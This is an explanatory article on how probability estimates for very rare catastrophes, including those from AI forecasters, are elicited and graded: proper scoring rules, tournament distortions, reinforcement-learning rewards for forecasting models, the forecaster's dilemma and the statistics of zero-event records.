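# Eliciting and Checking AI Probability Estimates for Very Rare Catastrophic Events

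## What a probability for a rare catastrophe means and how forecasts are graded

A low-probability estimate gives a probability below about 1% that a defined event will happen within a defined period. Engineers and insurers have used such estimates for decades, for events such as reactor accidents and floods. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute began publishing estimates made by AI models for global catastrophes, meaning events that kill at least 10% of the world's population. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), which announced its risk dashboard AIRO, gave a 0.01% probability that AI would cause such a catastrophe within twelve months.

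Suppose another AI system had answered 0.1%, ten times the first system's 0.01%. Both estimates make a year without a catastrophe very likely, with a chance of 99.9% on one and 99.99% on the other. If the twelve months pass without a catastrophe, nobody will be able to say which estimate was better. This difficulty affects any later attempt to grade the estimates. It also affects elicitation, the procedure for getting a probability from a person or a model, which includes the wording, format, incentives and way of combining answers.

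### What the number means

A probability for a rare catastrophe expresses a degree of belief. A forecaster who gives a 0.01% chance for the coming year expects the catastrophe about as much as drawing the single marked ball from an urn of 10,000. This does not imply that a catastrophe happens once every 10,000 years. AI systems will change from year to year, so the same forecaster could give a very different probability for 2040. If the annual risk did stay fixed at 0.01%, the chance of at least one catastrophe over a century would be about 1%. At 0.1% a year, it would be about 9.5%.

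Some degrees of belief can be based on how often similar events have happened in the past, which is called the base rate. If 3 of a rocket's last 100 launches failed, the base rate of failure is 3%, and a forecaster who knows nothing else about the next launch should estimate a 3% chance of failure. Ezra Karger, the Forecasting Research Institute's research director, explained in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that human extinction caused by AI has no base rate, unlike death by lightning, where last year's data help estimate this year's risk. He put other questions in between, such as the chance that lightning will kill a random person fifty years from now. Past data are less useful for that question because technology may change the risk in the meantime. Without a base rate, an estimate for an AI-caused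 catastrophe has to rely on arguments about how the event could happen and what would have to go wrong on the way.

### Why the order of magnitude matters

The usual way to use a small probability in a decision is to multiply it by the loss. A global catastrophe kills at least 10% of the world's roughly 8 billion people, or 800 million. Using that minimum, an annual probability of 0.01% gives 80,000 expected deaths for the year, and 0.1% gives 800,000. A safeguard that costs $800 billion and halves the risk for that year would avert 40,000 expected deaths at $20 million each on the lower estimate, or 400,000 at $2 million each on the higher one. A government willing to spend up to $10 million to save a life would reject the safeguard at 0.01% and buy it at 0.1%.

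Disagreements in the middle of the scale change the expected loss proportionally much less than disagreements about very small probabilities. Moving from 50% to 60% raises it by a fifth, while moving from 0.01% to 0.1%, less than a tenth of a percentage point, raises it tenfold. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Karger made the same comparison using estimates of 0.3% and 3% for human extinction through AI by 2100. He added that percentage points still matter for some purposes, for example when a policymaker who wants to keep a risk below 5% has to know whether it exceeds that limit.

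The absolute probability also determines which risk to work on. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) points out that halving a threat of 1 in 1,000 is worth more than halving a threat of 1 in 100,000. The first lowers the probability by 0.05 percentage points and the second by 0.0005, a hundred times less. An agency that cannot tell threats of these two sizes apart has no sound way to set its priorities.

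### Resolved questions, calibration and scoring rules

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent much of his career studying experts whose predictions were too vague to test. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) summarizes his remedy as tying the forecast to an objective measure, setting a deadline and waiting. A question framed this way is resolved once its outcome is known. "Will the launch on 1 March fail?" resolves on 1 March, but a warning that the economy may soon run into trouble never resolves, because it has no measure or deadline.

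Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, and it can be checked once enough questions have resolved. A forecaster who gives a 3% chance of failure to each of 1,000 launches is well calibrated if about 30 of them fail. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, so it cannot be judged from a single one. Someone who repeats the base rate before every launch may be perfectly calibrated and still unable to tell a sound rocket from one with a cracked tank, so a good forecaster needs more than calibration.

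A scoring rule grades each forecast by a formula based on the stated probability and the outcome. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) uses the example of a weather forecaster to show that the most natural formula is a bad one. That formula pays the forecaster the probability she gave to whatever happened, which is *p* if the event occurs and 1 − *p* if it does not. For the rocket, a forecaster who believes 3% and says so can expect 0.03 × 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.97, or about 0.94. If she says 0%, she can expect 0.97, so the rule rewards her for rounding a small risk down to zero.

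A proper scoring rule removes this temptation, because stating one's true belief gives the best expected score. In the notation of Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, adapted to a yes-or-no event, let S(*p*, *q*) be the average penalty that a forecaster expects when she believes *q* and reports *p*. The rule is proper if

S(*q*, *q*) ≤ S(*p*, *q*) for every *p* and *q*,

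and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when *p* = *q*. Two strictly proper rules dominate in practice.

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (*p* − *y*)², with *y* = 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

A forecast of 3% for a launch failure scores 0.0009 if the launch succeeds and 0.9409 if it fails, and lower scores are better. If a forecaster believes the probability is *q* and reports *p*, her expected penalty is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which equals (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). Her report affects only the squared term, which is zero only when she reports what she believes, so the rule is proper. Karger and colleagues, among others, give a doubled version of the score, which runs from 0 to 2.

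The log score, which goes back to a 1952 paper by I. J. Good, depends only on the probability given to what happened:

Log score = −ln(*p*) if the event happens, and −ln(1 − *p*) if it does not.

Under the log score, the same 3% forecast of failure scores about 0.03 if the rocket succeeds and about 3.51 if it fails. If a forecaster says 0% and the rocket fails, her Brier score is 1, the worst possible, but later forecasts can still improve her average. Her log score is infinite. For this reason, Neyman recommends the log score when the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities matters.

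Waghmare and Ziegel note that different proper rules can rank the same imperfect forecasters differently, however much data there is. Public forecasting sites differ in the rule they use. Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, and Metaculus uses the log score. A cruder rule, which counts a forecast as right if it falls on the correct side of 50%, is also proper in the weak sense, but it would give forecasts of 0.01% and 10% the same score. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains that such a rule cannot distinguish between forecasts on the same side of its threshold.

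### Tournaments, markets and AI forecasters

In a forecasting tournament, organisers put the same questions to many participants and score the answers as the questions resolve. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, traces the idea to the 1980s, when Tetlock began to collect testable predictions from political and economic experts. Tetlock reported in his 2005 book that the experts did barely better than chance. In a 2015 book with Dan Gardner, he described a small group of people who did far better and called them superforecasters. The word now means someone selected for an exceptional record in past tournaments, such as scores that stay near the top over hundreds of questions.

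People in a prediction market reveal their beliefs by buying and selling contracts. A typical contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not, so traders can read a price of 3 cents as a probability of roughly 3%. Anyone who believes the chance is 6% expects to gain by buying, and those purchases push the price up. Karger and colleagues prefer to ask forecasters for probabilities directly and combine the answers statistically, at least for existential risks. They argue that such polls tend to beat markets on questions that run for months or years and are better for identifying skilled forecasters.

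An AI forecaster is a language model, used alone or with search tools and other software, that estimates the probabilities of future events. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes the usual design as a leading general-purpose model inside a "scaffold", a program that uses prompts and tools to guide the model through a long research process. The models behind the 0.01% catastrophe estimate work this way. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's project page, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model chooses its own web searches, reads sources and submits probabilities with a short rationale.

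AI forecasters have made probability estimates easier to get. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) recalls that getting a forecast as good as the best human ones used to mean hiring superforecasters, which took several weeks and cost thousands of dollars, or hoping that a prediction market had listed the right question. An AI forecaster will answer almost any question. Opinions of their skill have also changed quickly. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that the best language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. He changed his mind in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), partly because of scores on ForecastBench, a public test of forecasting skill. AI systems now produce catastrophe estimates every week, but their reputation is based on forecasts about other subjects. Alexander lists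 as an open problem how their success declines on less traditional kinds of questions.

### Incentive, accuracy and checkability

For rare catastrophes, three easily confused questions have different answers: whether a forecaster has a reason to report carefully, whether the resulting estimate is good, and whether anyone could tell if it is.

A proper scoring rule gives forecasters a reason to report carefully only if the question resolves while they still care about the reward. Karger told 80,000 Hours that his team was "a bit stuck" on questions about 2100, since few people will work harder today for ten dollars at the end of the century. Without that incentive, other motives can shape forecasts. Harford mentions attention and reputation, and recalls Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster whose methods worked poorly but who heavily advertised his more successful predictions. Another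 motive is advocacy. If policymakers ignore any risk below 1%, a worried forecaster has reason to say 1% whatever she believes.

Some scholars would change the scoring rule to punish underestimates of existential risk more than overestimates, because they consider underestimates the worse mistake. Karger and colleagues reject this. They want forecasters to report what they believe and policymakers to weigh the harm from each kind of error afterwards. Their approach is better because a decision-maker who multiplies an inflated probability by the full loss counts the same caution twice. AI forecasters aren't paid, but developers who train or select a model by its forecasting score still need resolved questions to compute that score.

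Strictly proper scoring rules encourage people to report their best judgment, but they do not guarantee that this judgment matches the ideal forecast, as *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) observes. A forecaster can sincerely report a belief that is wrong by a factor of a hundred, and such errors seem more likely when probabilities are small. Karger and colleagues cite long-standing psychological research in which people give near-zero chances too much weight when a question draws attention to them and otherwise tend to ignore them. For a one-off event, it is unclear even what the accurate number would be, because there is no frequency to compare the estimate with. The nearest equivalent is the probability that a very good reasoner would reach from all the evidence available at the time.

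An accurate estimate of a very rare event's probability may look no different from a poor one. Discussing events with a one-in-a-billion chance, Karger told 80,000 Hours, "Someone could have said 1%. Someone could have said one in a million." Almost certainly none of the events would happen, and nobody would learn who was right. Estimates for rare events can still be graded when there are enough cases. Lightning kills very few people, but the population is so large that the deaths make a usable statistic, and a researcher can check a guess against it in minutes. Global catastrophes don't provide enough cases for such a statistic.

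Karger and colleagues describe a trade-off between rigor and relevance. The relevance of questions that resolve soon is debatable, while questions directly about catastrophe may take decades to resolve. Harford notes that setting a deadline and waiting is not a fully satisfactory way to check forecasts of human extinction. He sees more promise in forecasts of smaller losses of money or life, which people can observe and which might be informative about larger losses. How informative they are depends on whether small and large disasters have the same causes.

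## Theory: what scoring rules reward at tiny probabilities

Under any strictly proper scoring rule, a forecaster who misreports her belief worsens her expected score by an amount that depends on the rule and the probability. For probabilities below 1%, a careless answer can worsen it by almost nothing.

### The cost of a tenfold error

Suppose an event has true probability *q* and a forecaster reports *p*. The cost of her error is her expected score minus the expected score of someone who reports *q*. For the Brier score, that leaves only the squared term of the expected penalty worked out earlier:

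Brier cost = (*p* − *q*)².

Under the log score she expects −*q* ln(*p*) − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*). Subtracting the expected score for an accurate report gives

Log cost = *q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)).

Statisticians call this quantity the Kullback-Leibler divergence. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

| True probability | Reported probability | Brier cost | Log cost (nats) |
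|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.000081 | 0.0067 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.000081 | 0.0141 |
| 50% | 50.9% | 0.000081 | 0.00016 |
| 5% | 50% | 0.2025 | 0.49 |
| 50% | 5% | 0.2025 | 0.83 |

The Brier penalty depends only on the distance between the stated and true probabilities, so it penalizes mistaking 0.1% for 1%, or the reverse, exactly as much as saying 50.9% instead of 50%. The log score penalizes the tenfold errors in the first two rows about 40 and 90 times as much as the error near 50%. But it still penalizes them about 60 to 70 times less than the tenfold errors in the last two rows.

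The expected penalty for misreporting a probability shrinks as the event gets rarer. If the forecaster reports *m* times the true probability *q*, and both probabilities are small, the penalty is close to *q*(*m* − 1 − ln *m*) under the log score and is *q*²(*m* − 1)² under the Brier score. Making the event ten times rarer divides the penalty for the same relative error by 10 under the log score and by 100 under the Brier score. Reporting 0.1% for a catastrophe whose true probability is 0.01% adds an expected penalty of about 0.0007 nats under the log score and less than a millionth of a point under the Brier score.

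The log score gives an infinite penalty to a 0% forecast that turns out wrong, but for moderate errors it penalizes overestimates more than underestimates by the same factor. When the true probability is 0.1%, reporting 1% adds 0.0067 nats to the expected penalty, while reporting 0.01% adds only 0.0014. A report has to be more than 2,000 times too low before it adds as much as one that is ten times too high. The asymmetry is much stronger under the Brier score, where rounding 0.1% down to zero adds 0.000001 to the expected penalty, 1/81 of what reporting 1% adds.

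Overstating a tiny probability tenfold can cost a forecaster very little money. If an organizer pays $100 minus $100 times the Brier score, a forecaster who reports 1% when the true probability is 0.1% loses less than one cent in expectation compared with reporting 0.1%. With a log score at $100 per nat, her expected loss would be 67 cents.

### Why properness does not secure effort

Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster maximizes her expected score by reporting her honest estimate, even if she has done no research. *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision* (Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg, 2021) models her decision about how much research to do. The forecaster has to predict whether a biased coin will land heads tomorrow, and at first she considers every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely. Today she may flip the coin as often as she likes, at a cost of *c* per flip. After *k* heads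 in *n* flips, she estimates the probability of heads as (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

Let *R*(*p*) be the expected reward of an honest forecaster who believes *p*. After *n* flips, one more flip raises her expected reward by about *p*(1 − *p*)*R*″(*p*)/2*n*², where *R*″ measures how sharply the reward curve bends. She stops when this gain falls below *c*, which happens after about

*n* ≈ √( *p*(1 − *p*)*R*″(*p*) / 2*c* ) flips.

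Under the Brier score, *R*″ equals 2 everywhere, so she buys fewer flips as *p* approaches zero. She buys about one-sixteenth as many for a coin that lands heads 0.1% of the time as for a fair coin, and about one-fiftieth as many at 0.01%. Under the log score, *R*″ equals 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)), which cancels the factor in front of it, so she buys about the same number at every probability. The approximation holds when flips are cheap enough for her to buy many.

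With equal effort, a forecaster still estimates rare events with less relative precision than common ones. To estimate a probability of 0.1% with the same relative precision as one of 50%, she would need about 1,000 times as many coin flips, and the log score gives her no reason to make them.

Neyman and colleagues condense a rule's effect on effort into an "incentivization index":

Ind = ∫₀¹ ( *x*(1 − *x*) / *R*″(*x*) )^(1/4) d*x*.

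When each flip costs little, the forecaster's average error is proportional to this index, so lower is better. With the rules scaled to cost the organizer the same, the index is 0.260 for the log score, 0.279 for the Brier score, and 0.253 for the best possible rule. These small differences are a poor guide to how the rules perform on rare events, because the index measures absolute error averaged over coins of every bias, and coins with a less than 1% chance of heads make up a hundredth of the range.

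### Tournament rules that undo a proper score

Organizers rarely pay forecasters their raw scores. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) examines the effects of prizes and adjustments that change how scores translate into rewards. If only the top forecaster wins a prize, predicting an unlikely outcome can improve a forecaster's chance of winning, because everyone else has predicted the likely outcome and the one who predicted the unlikely outcome wins if it occurs.

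In a simulated five-question tournament on numerical quantities, one contestant knew the true distributions and faced 30 rivals. When she reported honestly, she finished in the top three 13.46% of the time. Distorting one forecast raised this to 16.2%, and distorting two raised it to 17.3%. The incentive to distort forecasts weakened as the number of questions grew, and was much weaker after about ten.

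A less obvious failure came from the rule that Good Judgment Open and similar sites used, which multiplied a forecaster's Brier score by the share of the question's lifetime during which she had a forecast in place. If an event happens early, the question closes early, and the first few days count as its whole lifetime. If nothing happens, the same days count for very little. A forecaster should therefore start high and come down later. Suppose an event will either happen on the first day, with probability *t*, or not at all, and the question otherwise stays open for two years. With *f* as the first day's share of the two years, her best opening report is

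*t* / (*t* + (1 − *t*)*f*).

This gives 88% for a belief of 1% and 42% for a belief of 0.1%. Sempere and Lawsen print 99.86% for the 1% case, which does not follow from their formula. They suggest the flaw might have applied in full to a question about nuclear war at the start of the Cuban missile crisis.

Averaging scores causes a different problem, because forecasters can improve their average by choosing which questions to answer. A forecaster who wants a good average Brier score should skip uncertain questions, even when she knows the exact probability. Rare events look attractive because her expected score is close to zero, the best possible, whatever small probability she enters. They stop being attractive when she is scored relative to the crowd. If the crowd says 5% and she knows the event is impossible, she gains only 0.0025 on the crowd by saying 0%. Sempere and Lawsen observe that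 good forecasters tend to gain more than 0.05 per question, so correcting the crowd's mistake would lower a good forecaster's average.

Some platforms do not let forecasters enter very small probabilities. Metaculus accepts probabilities from 0.1% to 99.9%, so nobody could enter AIRO's estimate of 0.01% there. In 2021 the software behind Good Judgment Open took only whole percentages, so a forecaster who believed 0.1% had to choose between 0% and 1%. Under the log score, a floor keeps the worst penalty finite. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the site's Baseline score, a rescaled log score, runs from −897 to +99.9 on yes-or-no questions. On that scale, lowering a forecast from 1% to 0.1% gains 1.3 points if the event does not happen and loses 332 if it does.

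Forecasters face no real penalty for giving too low a probability when the event is human extinction. The forum page *some global catastrophic risk estimates* records a half-joking comment from Metaculus that the best strategy for forecasting human extinction by 2100 is to enter the lowest number allowed, because survivors will collect the points and otherwise no one will care.

### What signal is left for training an AI forecaster

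AI developers use scoring rules to train and grade forecasters. In reinforcement learning, a model answers a question several times, a program scores each answer against the known outcome, and the training algorithm makes the better-scoring answers more likely. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes outcome rewards for live yes-or-no questions as sparse and delayed.

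The choice of scoring rule affects what a model learns. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained copies of one open model on 7,076 questions about news events, each with a different proper scoring rule. On 965 new questions, the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies was 4.3 percentage points after training on the log score and 5.7 after training on the Brier score, compared with 11.0 for the untrained model. The two trained models had nearly identical Brier scores, 0.1653 and 0.1648.

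This training, in which about 27% of the events happened, could not teach the models anything about probabilities below 0.1%. The program raised every lower answer to 0.1% before scoring it, so answers of 0.01% and 0.1% earned the same reward. Just above 0.1%, rewards differ only slightly between answers. The model answered each question eight times. If its answers to one question range from 0.1% to 1% and the event does not happen, the best and worst answers differ by 0.0001 under the Brier score and 0.009 under the log score. For answers between 40% and 60%, the differences would be 0.2 and 0.41. Whenever a rare event does not happen, the lowest answer scores slightly better than the rest. If the event's true probability is 0.1%, it happens, and higher answers score better, only about once in a thousand questions.

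A common training step can undo the correction. The GRPO algorithm subtracts the average reward of a group of answers from each answer's reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The division makes small differences in reward count as much as large ones, so the rare, severe penalty for a confident mistake loses its effect. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a model this way on the Brier score, using 10,000 questions from the betting site Polymarket. The model sometimes gave a probability of exactly 0 to events that were merely unlikely, such as Donald Trump saying "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event. Of its forecasts, 39.3% were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% for a model trained without the division, though some of the second model's answers contained gibberish.

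Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, reproduced the problem using simulated questions with known true probabilities. They used the log score to reward a model that could output any probability from 1% to 99%. With the division, the model learned to output 1% whenever the true probability was below 50% and 99% whenever it was above. Without the division, the model was well calibrated.

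A formula from Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, shows how far the target moves. For a yes-or-no event, and leaving out a small stabilizing constant, GRPO trains the model toward a probability whose odds are

*q*/(1 − *q*) × *σ*₀/*σ*₁,

where *σ*₁ is the spread of the scores that the model's answers would receive if the event happened, and *σ*₀ the spread if it did not. When the answers cluster tightly around *p*, the ratio *σ*₀/*σ*₁ is about *p*/(1 − *p*) under any smooth proper rule. If the truth is 1% and the model's answers already cluster there, training pushes them toward 0.01%. Ye and colleagues left out the division when they trained their own forecaster. They also note that the log score is no longer exactly proper once a program puts a floor under the probabilities.

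Changing the reward in other ways does not help much with rare events. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports better results from a reward that combines the Brier score with a point for a correct answer, because the Brier score alone gave little signal when the model had low confidence. This works when the model has to name the answer. On a yes-or-no question about a rare event, a model that answered "no" would get the point almost every time. The developers used the Brier score alone for yes-or-no questions.

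### The forecaster's dilemma

Years without a disaster provide little evidence about forecasters' skill, so people tend to judge them by the disasters that happen. After the 2008 financial crisis, newspapers celebrated the economists who had predicted it. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and a government official of involuntary manslaughter for failing to warn of the L'Aquila earthquake, which had killed 309 people. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) use these cases to introduce the general problem that grading only the disasters that happened rewards people who always predict disaster.

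They demonstrated this with simulated outcomes drawn from a bell curve. One forecaster had all the information available before each draw and stated the correct distribution. An "extremist" had the same information but shifted every forecast upward by 2.5 standard deviations of the outcomes. Over all 10,000 draws, the accurate forecaster had an average log score of 1.22 and the extremist 5.90, where lower is better. But an evaluation limited to the highest 5% of outcomes would have favored the extremist, who scored 1.88 on them, compared with 2.30 for the accurate forecaster.

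The cause is that the weight of a forecast in the grade depends on the outcome, which makes a proper rule improper. For a yes-or-no event, suppose the organizer multiplies the score by *w* when the disaster happens and by 1 when it does not. A forecaster who believes *q* then does best by reporting

*wq* / (*wq* + 1 − *q*).

If a scoring rule gives cases where a disaster occurs 100 times the weight of other cases, a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.1% gets the best expected score by reporting 9.1%. If the rule counts only cases where a disaster occurs, the best report is 100%. Lerch and colleagues recommend grouping cases by forecast instead of by outcome. An evaluator can safely collect every forecast below 1%, whatever happened afterwards, and check how many of the events occurred.

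For forecasts of quantities, such as a death toll, some proper rules emphasize extremes. The censored likelihood score treats all outcomes below a chosen threshold as a single result and grades the forecast in detail only above it. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) has a similar variant. With the threshold at the top 5% of outcomes, the accurate forecaster scored 0.164 and the extremist 2.205, which restored the correct order. A yes-or-no event has no such detail to grade, so the censored likelihood score becomes the ordinary log score.

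### Rules that put more weight on small probabilities

Yes-or-no forecasts allow a different repair, in which the weight depends on the probability scale and not on the outcome. Andreas Buja and colleagues showed in 2005 that every smooth proper rule for such events corresponds to a weight function *ω*(*t*) on the probabilities between 0 and 1. The cost of reporting *p* when the truth is *q* is

*B*(*q* | *p*) = ∫ from *q* to *p* of (*t* − *q*) *ω*(*t*) d*t*.

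Each *t* can represent a decision-maker who acts only if the probability exceeds *t*. The forecast leads her to the wrong choice when *t* lies between *p* and *q*, and her loss is proportional to the distance between *t* and *q*. The weight function sets how much decision-makers with each threshold count. For the government that would pay up to $10 million to save a life, the threshold for buying the $800 billion safeguard was 0.02%.

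The Brier score has a constant weight of 2, so that government's threshold counts the same as any other. The log score has a weight of 1/(*t*(1 − *t*)), which is about 250 times as large at 0.1% as at 50%. A rule that emphasizes low probabilities may still give little weight to tiny ones. For example, Beta(2,8), one of the rules Turtel and colleagues tested in 2026, has its greatest weight at 12.5%. At 0.1%, its weight is about 7% of the Brier score's when both rules have the same total weight.

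Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, designed a weight function for much rarer events. They study methods for estimating how often a small language model, given random input, will produce a particular token (a word or piece of a word). The probabilities lie between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Their Shifted-Power Bregman loss uses the weight (*t* + *ε*)^(−*α*), so that

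*B*(*q* | *p*) = ∫ from *q* to *p* of (*t* − *q*)(*t* + *ε*)^(−*α*) d*t*.

A method's score over many events is the average of its penalties, each multiplied by *q*^(*α* − 2 − *γ*). When *γ* is 0, the same relative error receives about the same weighted penalty however rare the event is. A higher *γ* gives rarer events more weight, so at *γ* = 1 an event ten times rarer counts ten times as much. The small constant *ε* keeps the penalty finite when a method returns an estimate of exactly zero.

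The exponent *α* determines whether overestimates or underestimates receive the larger penalty. The table below gives the penalties for tenfold errors when *γ* is 0 and *ε* is small enough to ignore.

| *α* | Comparable rule at small probabilities | Cost of a tenfold overestimate | Cost of a tenfold underestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Brier score | 40.5 | 0.405 |
| 1 | Log score | 6.70 | 1.40 |
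| 1.5 | None (symmetric) | 2.96 | 2.96 |
| 2 | Itakura–Saito loss | 1.40 | 6.70 |
| 3 | None | 0.405 | 40.5 |

Parulekar and Liu suggest an *α* of 1.5 for neutral comparisons of methods and 3 to 6 for audits of catastrophic risk, where a missed danger matters more than a false alarm. Karger and colleagues object to punishing underestimates more heavily, but their objection does not apply to a high *α* before the multiplication by a power of *q*, because the rule is still proper.

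The choice of *α* can reverse a ranking. QLD, one of the methods compared, tends to overestimate the probabilities of the rarest events. Parulekar and Liu's own method, GA-AMLS, has less bias, but its errors vary more from token to token. With *α* at 1.5, GA-AMLS did better on the one-layer and four-layer language models and roughly tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When the same estimates were scored with *α* at 2, QLD did better because its overestimates avoided the heavier penalty on underestimates.

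Multiplying by a power of *q* brings back a form of the forecaster's dilemma. Parulekar and Liu correctly point out that a forecaster who knows the probability has no reason to misstate it. Uncertainty about the probability can give her one. Suppose she thinks the true probability is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1%. Her probability for the event is the average, 0.505%, but with *α* = 1.5 and *γ* = 0 she minimizes her expected loss by reporting 0.1%. The distortion disappears when *α* − 2 − *γ* = 0, for example when *α* = 2 and *γ* = 0.

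Calculating the loss also requires the true probabilities. For the small language models, researchers estimated these by running about 4.3 billion random inputs through each model. An event with a probability of one in a billion still turned up only about four times on average, which gives a relative standard error of 48%. Researchers can't estimate the probability of a global catastrophe this way because they can't rerun the coming year.

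An evaluator could drop the multiplication and grade forecasts on real outcomes, putting 1 or 0 in place of *q*. That would make small probabilities matter more to the score, but it wouldn't add any outcomes. Lerch and colleagues explain this limit with the Neyman-Pearson lemma, which implies that when one of two fully specified forecasts is true, no test can identify it more reliably than one based on the difference between their total log scores. In simulations with about five observations expected in the extreme range, weighted scores gave no clear advantage over the plain log score.

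Suppose one forecaster gives 0.1% to each of 1,000 events and another gives 1%. Any proper rule then ranks them by how many events happen, and its weights only determine how many the 1% forecaster needs to win. She needs at least six under the Brier score, four under the log score, and three with *α* at 2. If none happen, the 0.1% forecaster wins under all of these rules, whether or not her estimate was right.

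## Theory: how little the outcomes can teach

If a forecaster correctly gives each of 1,000 independent events a 0.1% chance, there is a 37% chance that none of them will happen. Most of the evidence about low-probability estimates therefore consists of events that did not happen, and each non-event provides very little information.

### What a clean record rules out

Surgeons have the same problem with complications they have never seen. Suppose an event has probability *p* in each of *n* independent trials, so that the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A clean record rules out, with 95% confidence, every value of *p* that would have made it less than 5% likely. The largest value left is the solution of

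(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which is *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 is −ln(0.05), about 2.996, rounded up. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons for series of more than 30 patients.

After 300 operations without a death, the rule puts the death rate below about 1%. Lowering that bound to 0.1% takes 3,000 operations without a death, and lowering it to 0.01% takes 30,000. For global catastrophes, there is only one trial a year, so a century without one puts the annual probability below about 3%. By the exact formula, the four years since OpenAI released ChatGPT, taken alone, put the annual probability of an AI-caused catastrophe below 53%.

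The bound is a poor estimate of the rate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss a new contrast agent for radiology that caused no serious reactions in its first 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's known rate of 0.15%, although nothing suggests that the new agent is worse. They instead start from a prior, a probability distribution that describes beliefs about the rate before seeing the data. With a prior that averages 0.15% and puts 95% of its weight below 0.75%, the expected rate falls to 0.022% after the 167 patients. With a prior that treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, the expected rate after the same data is 0.59%, about 27 times as high.

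Using the upper limit as a cautious estimate can also backfire. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening program for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results. The probability that she had the disorder was below 2% if the rule-of-three limit was used as the test's false-positive rate. Winkler and colleagues' best estimate of that rate, 1 in 14,000, gave a probability of 5.3%.

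With only a few trials, the estimate depends almost entirely on the prior. Suppose one forecaster's belief about the annual risk of a catastrophe is equivalent to having seen one catastrophe in 100 years, and another's is equivalent to having seen one in 10,000 years. Ten years without a catastrophe lower the first forecaster's estimate from 1% to 0.91% and the second's from 0.01% to 0.00999%.

### How many questions separate two forecasters

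An evaluator can compare two forecasters by their likelihood ratio, which is the probability one gave to all the observed outcomes divided by the probability the other gave to them. Suppose the true probability is 0.1% on every question, and one forecaster says 0.1% while the other says 1%. The ratio is multiplied by 0.999/0.99, or 1.009, in favor of the accurate forecaster each time an event fails to happen, and divided by 10 each time one happens. On average, the logarithm of the ratio grows by 0.0067 per question, which is also the expected loss in log score from reporting 1% when the truth is 0.1%. Since ln(20) is about 3, the expected evidence reaches 20 to 1 after 3/0.0067, or about 450, independent questions.

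| True probability | Rival's forecast | Independent questions for an expected 20-to-1 case |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 4 |
| 1% | 10% | 42 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 450 |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 4,500 |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 2,100 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 9,700 |

The number of questions needed to build such a case against a tenfold overestimate of a small probability is about 0.45 divided by the true probability. If AIRO's 0.01% for an AI-caused catastrophe were right every year, an evaluator with one question a year would need about 4,500 years to build the case against a forecaster who said 0.1%. If 0.1% were right, the case against 0.01% would take less time, about 2,100 years, because a single catastrophe would multiply the ratio by ten.

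These numbers are averages, and individual records vary widely. In the 450-question example, no event happens 64% of the time, and the record then favors the accurate forecaster by 59 to 1. Exactly one event happens 29% of the time, which lowers the ratio to about 6 to 1. In the remaining 7% or 8% of cases, two or more events happen and the record favors the less accurate rival. With 1,100 questions, the accurate forecaster reaches at least 20 to 1 about 97% of the time. But at 20 to 1, an evaluator who initially thought the rival ten times as likely to be right would favor the accurate forecaster by only 2 to 1.

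The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) arrive at much larger numbers in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they forecast, with probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100%. One always reports the true probability, and the other does too, except that she reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. They calculate that an evaluator would need on the order of 100 million forecasts under the log score, or a trillion under the Brier score, to be 95% sure that the first forecaster scores better. They conclude that nobody can use a track record to detect a systematic overestimate of tail risks.

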